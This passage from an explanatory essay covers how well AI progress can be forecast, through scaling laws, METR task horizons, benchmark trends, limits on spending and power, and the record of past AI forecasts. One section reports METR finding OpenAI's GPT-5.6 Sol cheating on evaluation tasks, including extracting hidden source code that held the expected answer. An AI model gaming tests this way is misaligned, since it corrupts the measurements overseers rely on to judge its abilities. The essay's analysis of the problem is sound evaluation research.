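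The same paper cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ. If so, a developer could forecast a new model's loss and look up the abilities of an existing model with that loss. But this doesn't help with a loss that no model has reached yet, which is what a developer training the largest model so far most wants to know about.

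### Predicting reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers now often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, such as mathematical ones with checkable answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, they used an S-shaped curve:

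pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the computation so far, M is the computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time in a run and extended to 100,000 hours stayed close to the actual pass rate on new problems of the same kind. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted results well up to 45,000 hours. When the same training was repeated three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way.

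These forecasts cover a factor of two or three in computation, while OpenAI's covered a factor of thousands. The test is harder when more of the gain is left. With s = 2, close to the value in some of the runs, doubling the computation from M takes a model from 50% of its eventual gain to 80%. Doubling it from five times M takes the model only from 96% to 99%, so a forecast of no change would be almost as accurate.

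The close fits also came from training methods that stayed stable, while some alternatives broke down after about 4,000 hours. A forecaster has to know in advance whether a method will stay stable. The hindcasts on technology costs had the same weakness, since they left out technologies whose costs had not fallen.

The ceiling also depends on the method. In one experiment, doing part of the arithmetic more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. With smaller batches, the pass rate on similar problems kept rising while scores on other tests stalled, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have been a misleading guide to the other scores.

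### When a fitted law stops applying

A scaling law describes the results of one training method, so changing the method can act like a structural break. Even a small change can matter, as with the 2020 law that led developers to build models like Gopher. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, however much data it saw. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that this made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Kaplan's team therefore advised developers with ten times the computing budget to make their model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data, when both should have grown by a factor of about 3.2.

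Changing the training data also requires a new fit. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which better data lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter. Losses on different texts aren't comparable. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that switching the text used to measure the loss could change which of two training datasets looked better.

A formula for predicting a model's loss can remain accurate when the advice based on it no longer applies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 training tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half of Chinchilla's size could match its loss with about 2.6 times the data. Training it would take 30% more computation, but each use would take roughly half as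 much.

Other changes improve a model's abilities without affecting what the law predicts, which is the loss after the first stage of training. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out their intermediate steps improved their answers to mathematical problems, but only in models above a certain size. Neither asking for those steps nor adding reinforcement learning after the first stage changes that loss.

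A developer can deal with most of this by keeping the method fixed between its small runs and its large one, or by repeating the small runs after a change. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't know the method. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* instead builds scaling laws from about 100 publicly available models, without training any new ones. This is much cheaper, but the models come from different families, so the forecaster has to allow for large, uncontrolled differences between them.

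## How far can trends in AI ability be extended?

A developer can often predict the loss of its next model, but governments and employers want to know what AI systems will be able to do in a year or five. Forecasters usually predict this by extending a trend in test results. The best-known trend is in METR's task horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete.

### How METR measures a task horizon

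METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works like this:

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Paid professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable time for a task, someone estimates one.
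3. An AI model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
5. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR then plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line through the points.

The curve in step 4 is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

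Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve very flat:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
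| 48 hours | 30% |

The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks, so retrying a failed task often doesn't help. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system spends working, which is typically several times shorter.

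### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The last two columns extend Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours by one and two years:

| Models included | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 574 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 3,625 hours |

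After one year, the forecasts range from about one to five working weeks. After two years, they range from four weeks to almost two years of full-time work. All of them are longer than the tasks in the set, which take at most 30 hours, so METR would need new tasks to find out which forecast was right.

METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Across that range, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to between 58 and 128 hours in a year. The interval leaves out the most important risk, which is that the trend won't continue. METR calculates the interval by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, which only shows how much the slope depends on the tasks METR happened to choose.

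### Is it one trend or two?

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later, which suggests that progress sped up. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes two trends, the faster of which began during 2024, and links the change to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. A structural break is more believable when it coincides with a known change in method than when the only evidence is a bend in a chart.

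But the fastest rate is estimated from very few models. METR's January table covers 14 models, 11 of them the best available when they came out. At least two date from 2023, so at most 12 can count towards the trend since 2024. Those models also aren't independent observations, because several come from the same company, often as successive versions of one product, and all were tested on the same tasks, so a fault in the tasks would affect all their results.

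The choice of tasks can change the slope considerably. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models were the same.

The long tasks are a particular worry, because people had completed only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates. In a list of the method's limitations for METR (2026), one of its main authors passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, about six and a half doublings. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 were half as large, there would be one fewer doubling and the average doubling time would be 18% longer.

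Later data have left the longer trends almost unchanged. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, with doubling times of about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The rate since 2023 therefore seems the most sensible centre for a one-year forecast, though neither 43 nor 209 hours would be surprising. The rate since 2024 may be right, but it is too poorly supported to extend for several years.

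### How firm are the newest measurements?

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made all of them slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the mistake had inflated the newest models' horizons. The correction cut those horizons by up to 20%.

METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6:

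| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same steepness for all models | 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in their lengths | 5.3 hours |

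The second row looks absurd because giving the model better results on easy tasks shortens its horizon. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. When a model occasionally fails a very easy task, the program flattens the whole curve to make that failure less improbable, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. With no tasks over 30 hours, there is little evidence from long tasks to counter this shift.

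The method in the third row was the best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. The adjustment for task lengths is much more speculative, and METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%. Most of the alternatives fall within the published confidence interval, which often runs from about half the central figure to about double it.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry about whether the latest horizon is 12 or 16 hours. This is mostly right, because at a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 7.2 hours instead of 12 delays every later milestone by only about three months. But the slope is calculated from the horizons, so an error that inflates only the newest models' horizons, as several of these do, also makes the slope too steep.

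In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it accurately.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

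How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length and solves 50 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if testers count cheating as failure, 62.5% if they discard those attempts, and 70% if they count them as successes. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, the difference between 50% and 70% changes the horizon by a factor of four.

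On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

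### Why a single test gives a short trend

A task horizon has no upper limit, but scores on most tests can't exceed 100%. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach their ceiling, or "saturate", within two years of release. Some lose their value sooner because their questions or answers leak into the models' training data.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than that. The benchmark measures how efficiently an AI system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By late July the best score was 30%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives about 40% for September, while a line through the last two passes 100% before the end of October.

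An S-curve avoids predicting impossible scores, but three points barely constrain its shape. The score also depended heavily on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", a layer of software that rival developers couldn't use. That gap was larger than the gain over the preceding six weeks.

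Once models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. That result can't extend the series of ARC-AGI-3 scores, because 12% on one test and 62.7% on another don't measure ability in the same unit.

### Putting many tests on one scale

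Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt to create a common unit. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at the same time. In its simplest form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty)))

where s sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose s is 1, an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and a hard one has a difficulty of 4 (all numbers here are invented):

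| Model | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

Each model is 2 units better than the one before, but the gains shrink from 22 points to 4 on the easy test, which looks like a slowdown, and grow from 22 points to 46 on the hard test, which looks like an acceleration. The index separates the models' progress from the tests' difficulty. It can also compare A with C even if they never took the same test, as long as models like B took both tests. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), calls this kind of "benchmark stitching" a sound framework for extrapolation.

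Epoch estimated that the best score on its index was rising by about 15 points a year in data up to the end of 2025, and about 14 in data up to September 2026. The trend held steady for most of a year, even as models neared the maximum score on several individual tests. Epoch also found that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This supports a break in the METR series, but only partly, because the two measures cover many of the same models.

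Still, whether growth looks steady depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. METR's series looks like a straight line if the axis shows doublings, and a steeply rising curve if it shows hours. So a steadily rising index is no evidence that AI's usefulness or danger is growing at a steady rate. A forecaster can reasonably use it to predict next year's index, and from that the likely scores on existing tests.

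### Can the inputs keep growing?

A trend in ability lasts only as long as whatever drives it. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of the past decade into three parts:

- Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year.
- Spending on that hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms need about a third as much computation each year to reach the same result.

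These factors multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at six times a year instead of three, which alone would make effective compute eight times as large after three years.

Gelsinger checked the trend in clock speeds by extending the other quantities that have to move with it, and the same check works here. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on AI hardware this year. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, it will reach almost $10 trillion in five years and about $950 trillion in ten, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Growth in spending must therefore slow within the decade, and almost certainly well before its end.

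Electricity is a similar problem. The computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If we assume that chips do 1.5 times as much computation per unit of energy each year and that training runs stay the same length, the largest run would need 2.7 times as much power every year. If the largest run uses 100 megawatts today, the largest run in five years would need 13.5 gigawatts, about as much as a dozen large nuclear reactors produce.

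Progress could continue more slowly if spending stopped growing. Suppose the task horizon depends only on effective compute, and hardware and algorithms continue to improve. Effective compute would then grow 4.5 times a year instead of 11.25, and the horizon would double every 210 days instead of every 131. It would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 40 hours after a year, instead of 83. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers use computation to find better algorithms. Training larger models would also do less to make up for it, since scaling laws describe diminishing returns.

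AI systems might have the opposite effect by speeding up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found that progress at Anthropic, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

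The trend in AI ability is unlikely to stop suddenly in the next year or two, because money is already committed and chips are already on order. Beyond that, extending the trend assumes that somebody will keep paying for it or that better algorithms will make up for any shortfall in spending.

### From test scores to useful work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, unlike much paid work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but estimated that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecast of 83 hours for software therefore doesn't apply to office work.

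Extrapolation is least useful for work that AI can't do at all yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, illustrates this with a 2016 table of what AI systems could do, which included neither programming nor answering questions. Forecasters had no trend in those abilities to extend, and anyone who predicted only improvements in the listed abilities would have badly underestimated the next decade. Erdil would instead ask how hard each task is in itself and what resources the human brain needs for it. This approach can cover tasks that AI can't do yet, but it relies on much less certain estimates.

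OpenAI has begun to publish results from its researchers' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks unaided. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
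| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon for real work is far below METR's measurements. METR had measured a horizon of 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which was already seven months old by March. But the implied horizon doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's trends since 2019 and since 2023. The growth rate seems to have carried over from tests to real work much better than the horizon itself.

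The 80% figures are less encouraging, since they hardly rose. They are also weaker evidence, because they describe tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's two groups. Yet Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from internal data at OpenAI and Google. He estimates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as the real one inside OpenAI, and that the gap is widening. He overstates the case if he means that the benchmark trend contains no information about real work, but he is right that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

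The value of a longer horizon depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours for a task, and an AI agent succeeds at it half the time. If checking the result takes two hours, and she has to do the whole task herself after each failure, she spends six hours on average and saves a quarter of her time. If checking takes four hours, she saves nothing. Some work needs a success rate above 98% before anyone would automate it, and METR's set has far too few tasks to measure a horizon at that level.

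Unreliable agents can still be very valuable where mistakes are easy to spot. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. The agents' success rate in that survey ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. To forecast the economic effect, someone would need to know several things that a task horizon doesn't measure: how much of each kind of work there is, how long people spend instructing and checking the agents, and how both will change as the agents improve.

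## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI test scores have been too low, while many public predictions about AI agents and job losses have been too high. Enough forecasts have resolved to show this rough pattern, but the record is still short. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can judge calibration without them.

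### Early attempts to keep score

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like non-experts', and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. These similarities suggest that the experts had no special knowledge to draw on. Many of the dates were still in the future, so the study is better evidence of how people chose dates than of how accurate the dates were. The collection may also lean towards early dates, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a prediction.

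In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest with much better questions. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022:

| Test | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
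| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a MATH score of about 50% until 2025. But Google announced the 50.3% result on the day the question closed, and the forecast would have looked much better if the announcement had come a day later. Progress on the altered images was slower than the forecasters expected.

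### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting by 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. They forecast alone first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

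By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
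| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Their earlier success had been mostly on political questions.

The forecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

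Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals but still didn't beat extending the trend. Predicting no change would have failed on the four AI questions, but many of the others concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities.

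### The expert panel and the 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute now also asks a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for regular forecasts. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

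The test behind this apparent five-year error was tiny. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had 15 problems and each of the four leading models had solved one. The experts were in effect predicting that the best model would solve two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but the test had too few problems to measure the error in years.

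The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of the longest task horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter version of METR's usual measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

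The experts' forecast implied a slowdown. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every 216 days, slower than any of the three rates METR had calculated for its 50% horizon. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, the record would have reached 5.8 hours. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 6 hours.

Forecasters made some of their largest errors on questions with no trend to follow. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, but if it is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such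 a result by the end of 2027.

A different group did much better on test scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They had mostly found it through social media or the site's newsletter, and most expected very rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year. The starting scores below include o3, a model that OpenAI announced just as the survey began:

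| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

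A faulty test may partly explain the one forecast that was too high. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole test, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training.

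### Where forecasters were too optimistic

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research. It contains many numerical predictions for specific dates, which the project later graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each one, the project calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. If something took six months in the scenario and twelve in reality, the pace was 50%.

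Overall, the project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged the predictions by category because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters graded themselves, though they published the individual grades for others to check.

The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion, when the scenario had predicted about two. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The comparison for task horizons is ambiguous because the project had published a faulty chart. Horizons grew at 66% of the pace on that chart, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the project's model.

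The project was also too optimistic about how much AI was speeding up research, mainly because it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. Experienced programmers in a randomised trial by METR also overestimated how much AI would help. They expected early-2025 AI tools to cut the time they needed for a task by 24%, and economists and machine-learning researchers predicted cuts of nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including a later survey in which the median member of Anthropic's technical staff reported a doubling of coding speed.

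Company leaders and well-known researchers have made bolder predictions. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none at the end of that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five famous predictions by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. One was Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Another was OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

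We can't infer much about forecasters in general from a hit rate of one in five, because the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investment firm, grades its own predictions for the year ahead. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Neither list includes probabilities, so we can't tell whether 33 out of 69 reflects good calibration or overconfidence.

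Forecasts of job losses are the hardest to grade. In spring 2026 Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of these jobs within one to five years. He also sounds more hopeful now, but his forecast runs until 2030, so it hasn't failed yet.

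The leaders' change of tone is weak evidence, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist David Autor, quoted in Wolfe (2026), *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, suggests the leaders may have noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they expected, or realised such warnings were bad for business. The Decoder cites better evidence from the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. That counts against sudden mass unemployment, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects on particular groups, such as new graduates.

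### Does the kind of question matter?

Forecasters may underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what people will do with it. Similarly, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people were right that AI would improve quickly, but that the predicted transformation of the world hasn't happened. He is right that accurate predictions about AI's progress are not a reason to trust predictions about its effects. A better model is enough to raise a test score, but to replace an accountant, a firm must also reorganise its work, check the results and decide who is liable for mistakes.

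But forecasts of how much people would use and pay for AI were often too low. The table gives some examples, from Epoch AI and Todd:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
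| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |

The first forecast was low partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure. Many also expected revenue only to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

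People have bought and used AI faster than these forecasters expected. The forecasts that proved too high were mostly about AI working without supervision, AI replacing staff, and public alarm. Panels and surveys collected numerical forecasts that were later checked, while many of the claims about agents and jobs came from executives in interviews. Some of the apparent difference between kinds of question may therefore be due to who made the forecasts.

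The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because the same people answered every question. They were close on most test scores, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise each of its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. The medians were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

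### Should every forecast be moved earlier?

Missed forecasts of AI test scores don't by themselves justify moving every AI forecast earlier, because the misses are less independent than they look. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models suddenly getting better at reasoning. If that was a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

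The record of AI forecasts probably contains too many cases of rapid progress because of how tests are chosen. Researchers tend to write a test when models do badly on it but might soon do better, and AI companies then work to raise their scores. Forecasting contests are likely to pick tests that people are talking about, so a test on which scores never move attracts few forecasts. When scores are low, a forecast can also be too low by much more than it can be too high. If the best score so far is 7%, it can't fall, so a forecast of 13% can be at most 6 points too high but could be 87 points too low.

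Doubling every gain that the median forecaster expected in the 2025 survey, to correct for the earlier misses, would have improved one forecast and made the other four worse. The Cybench forecast would have gone from 20 points too low to 7 points too high. The FrontierMath forecast would have gone from almost exactly right to 15 points too high, and the SWE-bench forecast would have been an impossible 104%.

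How a forecast should be corrected depends on who made it. The AI Digest group expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he says he was still more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, although Epoch AI had published a corrected version of the test in the meantime, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Moving the panel's forecasts earlier would have made them more accurate, but the same adjustment would have made the AI Digest group's 2025 forecast less accurate.

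A more promising correction is to start from the recent trend and depart from it only with a reason. Todd explains that many of his early forecasts were too slow because he assumed a rate about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The panel's task-horizon forecast was also below the trend. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI systems' own forecasting scores and projected that the systems would match superforecasters in late 2026. The systems probably reached that level only a few months earlier than projected.

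AI systems could also be used to forecast AI. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) reports that, as of May, professional human forecasters still beat individual AI systems in Metaculus's direct comparisons. These contests also consist mostly of questions that close within months, so they don't test whether an AI system would have foreseen the jump in mathematics any better than people did.

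Starting from a trend helps only if someone has measured the right trend. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model of AI progress from separate estimates of spending, hardware and algorithms. In a later assessment, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander found that she had been close on spending and on computation per dollar, but had put improvement in algorithms at 30% a year when it was about 200%. Over five years, improvement of 30% a year multiplies the effect of a given amount of computing power by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Her estimate came mainly from a study of an older and easier task, on which researchers had already found most of the big efficiency gains. Making all her estimates more optimistic would have made the two close ones less accurate and, unless the adjustment was enormous, still left the third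 far too low.

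## Can the arrival of AGI, or a catastrophe from AI, be given a probability?

AGI forecasts current in 2026 range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of AGI and differing conditions attached to the forecasts, and readers tend to leave out both when they repeat the date.

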